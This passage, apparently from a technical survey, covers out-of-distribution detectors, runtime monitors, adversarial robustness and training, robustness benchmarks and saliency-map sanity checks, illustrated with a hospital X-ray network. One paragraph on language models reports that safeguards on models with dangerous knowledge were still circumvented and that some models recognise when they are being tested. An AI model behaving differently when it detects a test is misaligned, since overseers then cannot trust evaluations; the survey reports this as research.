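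Adversarial examples are hard to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts them as errors on in-distribution inputs, since people cannot tell them from ordinary images. Under a stricter definition they are OOD, because the training distribution would hardly ever produce that exact pattern of pixels. The classification matters little in practice, because an attacker who knows how the detector works can choose changes that fool the network and also keep the familiarity score high.

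### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities *p_k*. It needs no extra training and remains a strong baseline. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which it did best overall, though no method did best on every dataset and model. It still fails on the knee X-ray, which scores 0.99995.

ODIN, a method from 2017, modifies this score in two ways:

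1. It divides the logits by a high temperature before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change the order of the images, because the score then depends mainly on how far the largest logit is above the average logit.
2. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability, and then computes the score again. The increase tends to be larger for familiar images, so the two groups move further apart.

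Developers originally needed some OOD examples to tune ODIN, but a later version needs only ordinary ones.

Softmax probabilities do not change if the same number is added to every logit, so any score computed from them ignores the overall size of the logits. The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Lower energy should mean a more familiar input. Suppose a network with three classes produces these logits for two images:

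| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | −10.0 |
| (2, −8, −8) | 0.9999 | −2.0 |

The second set of logits is the first with 8 subtracted from each, so the probabilities are identical. A detector that rejects energies above −5 would accept the first image and reject the second. Such a detector helps if unfamiliar images produce weak responses throughout the network, so that even the largest logit is small.

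The knee X-ray has the opposite problem. If the logit for "healthy" stays at 0 and the logit for "pneumonia" rises with whiteness, the energy is about −2.1 for the clearest pneumonia image in the training set and −10 for the knee. The energy score would therefore rate the knee as the most familiar image of all.

### Scores from inside the network

Other detectors compare the network's activations for a new image with those for the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Developers compute the average activation vector μ_c for each class *c* and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary. The score is

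$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives deviations more weight in directions where the activations for the training images vary little. If the activations have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 400 in the second. A simpler method measures the distance to the nearest training images, without assuming anything about the shape of the classes.

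Neuron activity monitors use ranges instead of distances. Developers record each neuron's smallest and largest activation during training, and the monitor rejects an image if any neuron's activation falls outside its range. This would catch the knee image if the neuron that responds to whiteness never exceeded 2 in training and now reaches 10.

The ranges form a box, which may contain combinations of activations that never occurred during training. If two neurons had the values (3, 0) for healthy lungs and (0, 3) for pneumonia, a single box around both would also accept (3, 3). Developers can reduce the problem by grouping the training activations and drawing a smaller box around each group.

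All these methods depend on the quality of the original training. Hodge and colleagues describe tests of 20 detection algorithms. Wrong training labels reduced performance, and many of the algorithms could not distinguish out-of-distribution images from ordinary images that the network had misclassified. Correcting labels can therefore improve detection as well as diagnosis. Developers can also run a detector before deployment to find gaps in the training data.

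### Density models

A density model learns the distribution of the training images, *p(x)*, without labels, and a detector can then reject images with a low *p(x)*. This seemingly most direct solution can fail. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that such models can assign a higher likelihood to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than to ordinary ones.

Detectors that accept images with a high density *p(x)* can fail partly because the images with the highest density need not be typical. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels that each vary independently around mid-grey along a standard bell curve, a uniformly mid-grey image has the highest density, about *e*⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical image. The detector would accept this image, even though the source would practically never produce it because some of the 1,000 pixels always deviate from mid-grey.

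A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs better. In an example by Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because large negative numbers also get low scores but are almost never OOD. An incorrect model centred far to the left gives larger numbers lower scores and reaches 0.92, the best possible value. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, that model would score 0.08. An ideal detector needs the ratio of *p(x|OOD)* to *p(x)*, but ordinary training data provide no information about *p(x|OOD)*.

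### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested how well different checks work together on a network that locates the runway in images of a landing. They used three monitors:

- The *operational-domain* monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is inside a permitted approach cone, which begins 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- The *OOD* monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image. It rejects an image if any of these has an extreme value compared with the training images.
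- The *out-of-model-scope* monitor looks for signs that the network is making a mistake. It checks whether the values in the network's last layer lie inside boxes built from its correct detections in training.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. By a strict accuracy standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of the table give percentages of all images, and the last column can be calculated from them.

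| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operational domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out of model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues call this loss the availability cost and consider it too high for safety-critical systems.

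The OOD monitor did little better than chance. It rejected 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 3.9%. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their gains nearly add up, but the gains from random rejections would add up in much the same way. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly beat chance on these images, catching errors on 4.0% of them compared with 2.1% for random rejection. The operational-domain monitor has another justification, because it is meant to enforce the permitted conditions whether or not the network is right.

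The results were different on artificially damaged images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of the images. Rejecting everything is sensible when a camera has failed, but under the mildest noise the network was still right on 68.1% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those too. It also missed most errors under moderate frosted blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images and the monitor caught errors on 6.0%, presumably because this kind of blur changes the four measured properties less.

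Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input or other data about the situation. Under this definition, softmax, ODIN, energy, Mahalanobis distance and neuron boxes are all out-of-model-scope monitors, because they depend on how the trained network responds. An alarm from one of them could mean that the image is strange or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary image. Könighofer and colleagues put both kinds of method under outlier detection, so that category includes methods that target the input and methods that target the trained model.

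### What theory rules out

A detector has to work on OOD inputs that its developers have never seen. Fang and colleagues asked when this is possible in principle. They call OOD detection *learnable* for a family of situations if one algorithm, using only ordinary training examples, approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as the number of examples grows.

Suppose a fraction α of inputs is OOD. The error of a detector *h* is then a weighted average of its error on ordinary inputs and its error on OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if the best achievable errors combine in the same way:

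$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition fails if some inputs could be either ordinary or OOD. A blurred chest X-ray, for example, might come from a patient who moved or from a broken scanner. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistake on ordinary inputs, and one that rejects everything makes no mistake on OOD inputs, so both terms on the right can be zero. But no detector can be right about blurred images from both sources, so the left side is greater than zero. The best decision depends on how often scanners break, which cannot be learned from the training data.

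Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for any family of detectors that has limited capacity and can accept infinitely many inputs, provided that for every input the family includes a detector that rejects it. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^50,176 possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, a number with about 120,000 digits. Learnability therefore does not mean that a hospital could collect enough data.

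Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ordinary ones in content and style, so the theorems do not rule out useful detectors. They conclude that developers should expect to need different algorithms for different situations. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) extend the theory to the usual evaluation measures and again find both cases where learning is impossible and practical cases where it is possible.

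Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the required amount can vary. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. These results are less useful to a hospital than to a theorist, because a hospital cannot know in advance which case it is in, so it cannot tell how much data it needs.

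### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues object to detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with a classifier trained only on ordinary data. Such a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, but its training does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. Scores based on activations therefore measure whether the network's response is unusual, and scores based on its output measure whether the choice of label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source.

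In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because a network can tell cats from trucks without any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from ordinary images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues estimated how much better scoring could help by training a classifier directly on the activations for both ordinary and OOD images, which gave it information a real detector would lack. On a difficult test with ImageNet photographs, the classifier's error was above 5% even with activations from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, and no score based on the same activations could be expected to do better. Existing detectors did considerably worse, and much of the gap came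 from irrelevant features. In four smaller networks, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of OOD image often made detection of another kind worse.

Uncertainty scores did not reliably separate out-of-distribution images from ordinary ones. Photographs with several objects often produced uncertain answers even though they came from the training distribution. Pictures of striped textures produced the same range of confidence as ordinary photographs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the usual output scores also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average across 14 networks.

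Developers can include OOD examples in training, but this mainly helps the network detect similar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice. Another technique, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. It improved detection on most tests of unfamiliar classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted versions of familiar images. A hospital would usually prefer to have such images classified correctly instead of rejected.

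*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) attributes some of the poor results to faulty tests. It found a benchmark whose supposedly OOD set included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementing Li and colleagues' argument rather than refuting it, since its own tests also show a gap between existing detectors and ones with access to OOD data.

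A stronger reply is that a hospital may not need to know where an image came from. Dario and colleagues judge out-of-model-scope monitors by whether they catch errors, and a doubtful answer is worth checking even if the image is ordinary. By that standard, a detector can be right to flag a photograph with several objects. The reply does not excuse the detectors' failures on striped textures or knees, where the network is confident and wrong.

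The detectors also don't reliably find errors in other fields. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on networks that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Distance methods performed best, but their average AUROC was only 0.553, even with the best distance method chosen in hindsight for each setting. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding predictions at random and withholding them with perfect knowledge.

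Li and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing against a general-purpose detector but weaker against one built for a known problem. If a hospital's usual mix-ups are knees, side views and inverted images, a small classifier trained on examples of each can detect those inputs directly, though it may miss a new kind of mistake.

### Language models trained on the web

Developers can describe the X-ray network's training distribution as frontal chest X-rays from one hospital, but they can't draw such a boundary for a language model trained on much of the web. An input to the language model also can't belong to a class missing from its list, because the model has no list of classes and instead predicts tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

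The usual definition then covers too much. If the tokens in a 100-token prompt have an average probability of about one in ten, the whole prompt has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nearly every long prompt is therefore very unlikely under the training distribution, including ordinary requests that the model answers well. A request to turn a radiology report into a sea shanty may be new as a whole, although the model has seen many reports and many shanties.

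The term "out-of-distribution" is more useful when developers say which distribution they mean. One option is the data from a later stage of training. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, after further training on Multi-NLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, uncertainty scores also accepted over 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from a third, which is about as bad as guessing. But SNLI poses the same kind of problem as the training data, so accepting its examples is harmful only if the model gets them wrong.

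Filtering training data usually leaves a clearer boundary than accidental gaps in web data do, because developers know what they removed. In Rathi and Radford's filtered models, unfamiliarity could be used to detect medical inputs in general, but not inputs from individual branches of medicine.

Training text also lacks information about anything that happened after it was collected. A question about a drug approved since then may contain only familiar words, so a detector that examines the wording could accept it even though the model cannot know the answer. Semantic entropy would not reveal the problem if the model gave the same outdated advice every time.

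Models trained on web-scale data can help detect OOD inputs to narrower systems. Hodge and colleagues report that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, detected OOD images close to the ordinary classes with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it only the names of the outlier classes. CLIP's own training data may well have included those classes, in which case they were OOD only for the narrower task. A hospital could use such a model to check for knee X-rays, but only if someone included them in the list of outlier classes.

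For a hospital chatbot, it is more useful to check whether a request is permitted and how likely the answer is to be wrong than whether the request is unfamiliar. A request for tax advice probably resembles thousands of pages in the training data, but the hospital may still want the chatbot to decline it. A question about the dose of a common antibiotic is both familiar and permitted, but a wrong answer could injure a patient.

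## Making models robust to changed inputs

A detector that rejects every image from the hospital's new scanner prevents mistakes on those images, but it also makes the network useless for them. The alternative is to make the network robust enough to classify them correctly.

No network copes with every change, so a claim of robustness means little unless it says which changes it covers. Let *T(x)* be the set of altered versions of an image *x* that should keep the diagnosis *y*. The robust accuracy of a network *h* is the chance that it gets a random image right in every one of these versions:

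$$A_T(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,h(x')=y\ \text{ for all }x'\in T(x)\,\big]$$

Researchers study three kinds of change, and they do not measure them all in the same way:

- *Natural corruption* is accidental damage such as noise, blur or compression. Researchers usually report the average accuracy over a list of distortions instead of the worst case.
- A *change of domain* is a new source of images, such as another hospital. Nobody can write down *T(x)* for this, so developers have to collect labelled images from the new source and measure accuracy there.
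- *Adversarial alteration* is deliberate, so only the worst case matters, because the attacker will look for it.

A network's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. If it classifies every image correctly under nine out of ten distortions but misclassifies every image under the tenth, its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is zero.

### When to answer and when to abstain

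A radiologist could tell from an X-ray taken on the new scanner whether the patient has pneumonia, so the network should classify the image, and a robust network would do so correctly. A knee X-ray does not show whether the lungs are infected. A network can only give it a wrong or meaningless score, however robust it is, so a detector should stop the image.

A useful test of whether the system should attempt a diagnosis is whether a competent radiologist could make one from the image alone. If an X-ray is so underexposed that the lungs are a uniform black, the information is missing and the system should abstain, even though the image shows a chest. The right behaviour also depends on what the hospital has tested. It makes sense to send images from a new scanner to a radiologist until the network has proved accurate on them.

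### Why small changes add up

A change that nobody can see in any single pixel can still reverse a diagnosis, because a network adds up the effects of thousands of pixels. Take a linear model that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker may change every input by at most ε = 0.01, the largest possible change in the score is

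$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=0.01\times 10{,}000\times 0.01=1.0$$

The attacker reduces the score by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. An image that scored 0.8 then scores −0.2 and no longer triggers the alarm.

Random noise of the same size is almost harmless. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.01. Changing the inputs in the worst direction moves the score a hundred times as much, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A developer who tested only with random noise would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

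Deep networks are not linear, but many respond almost linearly to changes this small, so the same effect occurs in them.

### Augmentation, regularisation and transfer learning

A developer might use data augmentation to prepare a network for a new scanner, multiplying the brightness of each X-ray by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 every time the network trains on it, while keeping its label. The network then cannot rely on absolute brightness.

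The alterations must not change the correct diagnosis. Strong blur can erase a faint patch, and the network then learns to report pneumonia in images that no longer show it. Even a harmless-looking alteration can remove useful information. If the exact grey of the tissue helps distinguish an early infection from a healthy lung, randomly varying the brightness prevents the network from using that clue, even on images from the old scanner.

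Regularisation can encourage similar outputs for similar inputs directly. Mohseni and colleagues describe the typical form, which compares the network's outputs for two versions of the same image, *x* and *x′*:

$$\text{loss}=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

The function *d* measures the distance between the two outputs, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the network scores an X-ray 0.9 and a darkened copy 0.6, the squared distance is 0.09, and training pulls the scores together. A network that gave every patient the same score would have no penalty, so too large a λ makes the network insensitive to disease as well as to brightness.

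The second term does not contain the label, so a hospital can compute it for images from the new scanner before any radiologist has diagnosed them. Virtual adversarial training, a method that Mohseni and colleagues cite, uses unlabelled images in this way and chooses *x′* to make the distance as large as possible.

Mohseni and colleagues cite a transfer learning result from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that training a network first on ImageNet greatly improved its robustness on the much smaller CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks tested against adversarial attacks, the pretrained network from that work classifies 54.92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 44.04% for a well-known earlier network. The two are almost equally accurate on unaltered images. Their designs differ somewhat, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

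### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is augmentation with the worst alterations that developers can find. Mohseni and colleagues write the typical objective as a mixture of ordinary and worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the alteration δ that makes the loss as large as possible, without changing any pixel by more than ε. The outer part looks for parameters θ that keep even this loss small. In practice, the training procedure alternates between the two:

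1. It takes a batch of labelled X-rays and adds a small random change to each.
2. It computes how the loss depends on every pixel and moves each pixel a short step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. It trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images and, if λ is below 1, on the originals.
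5. It moves on to the next batch and computes new alterations, because the old ones no longer fit the changed network.

In the linear model, the inner search has an exact solution. The worst alteration lowers the score of any pneumonia image by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the score of 0.8 falls to −0.2. With the usual logistic loss, the image's loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80. Training can reduce this loss by raising the original score or by shrinking the weights, so here adversarial training acts as a form of regularisation. If a model reached 0.8 with only 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the same attacker could lower its score by at most 0.1.

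Training with ten steps per batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Faster versions take a single step from a random starting point, and Mohseni and colleagues report that these can be as effective. That seems to hold only for small alterations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared single-step and ten-step methods on CIFAR-100. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels (8/255), the single-step method had a robust accuracy of 22.7% and the ten-step method 23.8%. At 32/255, the single-step method dropped to zero, while the ten-step method kept 4.1%.

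### From ImageNet-C to LAION-C

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was long the standard test of robustness to natural corruption. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at several strengths to ImageNet photographs. The test was informative because networks at that time were trained only on clean photographs.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this no longer holds for models trained on images from the web, because those images include many blurred and badly compressed photographs. A high score may therefore reflect training on similar distortions rather than an ability to handle new ones. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small pictures of other things or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Their test has about 131,000 images in 16 broad classes.

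The 58 vision models tested averaged around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were much lower and varied far more. LAION-C was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two 2024 language models that accept images. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who classified the distorted images in a laboratory.

If a network handles blur, it makes no difference to the hospital whether the network generalises well or has trained on many blurred images. The difference matters when images change in ways nobody anticipated. LAION-C is only a rough substitute for such changes, because a network that recognises a dog in a mosaic may still misread images from a new scanner.

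### Results against adversarial attacks

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks, and lowers a result if someone finds a stronger attack. The table's CIFAR figures come from RobustBench, including its CIFAR-100 ranking. The ImageNet figure is the best that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports from the same leaderboard. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

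| Network and dataset | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018), CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best result, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best result, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Best result, ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Progress since 2018 has been substantial, but an attacker can still make the best network misclassify about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise get right. CIFAR-10 is also an easy task, yet the best network needed 300 million synthetic images for it, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. No hospital has that many X-rays, and a generator trained on the hospital's own images might reproduce their gaps. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024,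 so better results may exist.

The figures for robust accuracy are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. A method called MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 ranking with 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. MeanSparse also has the ImageNet record, but Bunzel gives only its AutoAttack result, so that figure may be too high as well. Four other published defences on the CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%. Mohseni and colleagues explain that developers can overestimate a defence because many attacks follow the gradient (the calculated effect of each pixel on the loss), and some defences merely make the gradient hard to compute.

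The measured accuracy of a network given ordinary adversarial training also depends on the attack used to test it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one network correctly classified 48.4% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs under a single 100-step attack, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up by adjusting the share of adversarial examples in training. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that a larger share tends to increase robustness and reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

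How much accuracy a robust network loses depends heavily on which ordinary network it is compared with. The best robust CIFAR-10 network is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with several such baselines. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, the ten robust networks with an exact design match were on average 14.0 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

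Comparing networks with the same design is the fairest way to isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it can still understate how much that training lowers accuracy. Many of the leading robust networks learned from millions of synthetic images, while Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinarily trained networks from published results, most of which didn't use such images.

Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that finds the trade-off inherent. The linear model suggests that robustness reduces accuracy because a robust model has to ignore weak but real clues. If each of the 10,000 inputs contains a little information about the disease, the most accurate model uses all of them, which lets an attacker's small changes add up. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that accuracy and robustness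 could be reconciled under a better definition of robustness.

One practical compromise is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. Two such combinations on RobustBench reach a clean accuracy of about 95.2%, higher than the ordinary network on the list, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%. Mohseni and colleagues describe another approach, in which developers train a single network and can adjust its balance between accuracy and robustness while it is in use.

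Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. Compared with an ordinary network that has 99.5% clean accuracy and fails on every attacked image, the best robust CIFAR-10 network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of the images are attacks. Against the weaker ordinary network on RobustBench, the threshold is 1.5%. A hospital where attacks are rare would make more wrong diagnoses with a robust network, so using one would make sense only if the attacked cases were much more serious than the others.

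### Robustness to one change but not another

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of alteration it uses. Most of the results above limit the change in each colour value. Another common limit applies to the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench sets this limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A change can meet either limit and still exceed the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total of 1.74, far above 0.5. But an attacker limited to a total of 0.5 could change a single value by 127 levels, while the per-value limit allows only 8.

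*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective kind of attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can alter an image to steer a model away from the right answer, but altering the image has no effect on a random guess.

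Larger alterations undo much of the protection. In the CIFAR-100 tests with ten-step training, robust accuracy fell from 23.8% at 8/255 to 15.6% at 12/255 and 10.9% at 16/255. A new scanner can easily change the brightness of an X-ray by 25 levels or more, so a good result at 8/255 is little evidence that a network will work on that scanner's images. The hospital would learn more by testing the network on a few hundred labelled images from the scanner.

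For language models, even defining the set of changes is difficult. A developer can limit the change to each pixel in an image to eight levels, but no comparable measure covers all the ways to reword a question without changing its meaning. A model may also need to stay accurate when a user phrases a question badly and keep refusing dangerous requests when a user disguises them, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Safety researchers reported in 2026 that people could still consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. They also warned that some models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a robustness test may not carry over to ordinary use.

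Some evidence suggests that robustness can carry over to new tasks if the kind of change stays the same. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studied small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learn a task from examples in their input. Adversarial training substantially improved their robust accuracy on image classes that were absent from training, but again reduced clean accuracy somewhat. On artificial data, a ten-layer model trained this way came close to the lowest possible error under attack, while one with ordinary training remained far from it despite abundant data. These models are much simpler than a chatbot and sorted inputs into two classes instead of writing text.

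### Whether a system is general enough

Könighofer and colleagues write that no automated procedure can check whether a system is general enough or make it more general. The second claim sounds too strong, since data augmentation and adversarial training run automatically and make networks more robust. But a person has to choose how the inputs are altered, and the improvement is mostly limited to those alterations.

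Their point about checking is harder to dispute. Once someone has chosen the dataset and the limit ε, AutoAttack can search for errors automatically, and formal verification can sometimes prove that no error exists within the limit. Neither method shows whether the limit covers the changes that will occur at the hospital. If a new scanner adds a faint grid that nobody included in *T(x)*, the network could pass every test and still fail on its first day of use.

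The hospital can still make the set of changes it tests less arbitrary. Its maintenance records show which scanners it will replace, and its archive contains images that staff had to retake because of blur or poor exposure. Testing the network on these changes would give a separate accuracy for each one, which is more informative than a single robustness score. For changes missing from the records, the hospital has to rely on detectors and on radiologists who notice when the network's answers stop making sense.

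## Making decisions interpretable, and how this relates to robustness

Radiologists can spot a senseless answer more easily if they know how the network reached it. A *post-hoc explanation* uses a separate method to explain a trained network's decision without changing the network. A model that is *interpretable by design* has a structure restricted so that people can follow the computation itself.

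### Dividing a score among the parts of an image

LIME and SHAP are widely used post-hoc methods. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of an image and fits a small linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each adds.

Suppose the X-ray network gives an image a score of 0.86 (an invented figure), and a radiologist wants to know how much the portable mark, a hazy patch and the outline of the heart each contribute to it. The method hides regions by filling them with average grey and runs the network on every combination of hidden and visible regions.

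| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Mark | 0.40 |
| Patch | 0.30 |
| Heart | 0.10 |
| Mark and patch | 0.80 |
| Mark and heart | 0.40 |
| Patch and heart | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.86 |

If *v(A)* is the score when only the regions in *A* are visible, and *N* is the set of all *n* regions, the Shapley value of region *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\big]$$

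The formula uncovers the regions one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averages the amount region *i* adds to the score. The mark adds 0.30 in the three orders where it is uncovered before the patch and 0.50 in the three where it is uncovered after, so its value is 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the patch and 0.03 for the heart. The three values add up to 0.76, the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. A radiologist would rightly worry that the mark counts for more than the patch.

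The calculation requires 2ⁿ combinations for an image with n regions. For 49 regions this is about 563 trillion, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. The partly grey images are also unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to them erratically.

Even exact Shapley values leave out part of the network's behaviour. A second network that always adds 0.40 for the mark, 0.33 for the patch and 0.03 for the heart would have the same Shapley values for this image as the first. But hiding the mark would lower the second network's score to 0.46 and the first one's to 0.36, because in the first network the mark and the patch reinforce each other. If the hospital raised an alarm for scores above 0.4, hiding the mark would stop the alarm with the first network but not with the second, even though both have the same explanation.

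Saliency maps assign a value to every pixel instead of every region. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the network's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Other versions multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, or add up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one (integrated gradients). Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. GradCAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, which is the last to preserve the image's layout.

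### Do the maps depend on the model?

Researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked plausible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that do not rely on appearance:

1. The *model randomisation test* replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially.
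2. The *data randomisation test* trains the same design on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training data. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

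Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers randomised only the top layers of a photograph classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero, if they included whether each pixel was evidence for or against the answer. But the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible through several more layers of randomisation, so a person could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing both checks.

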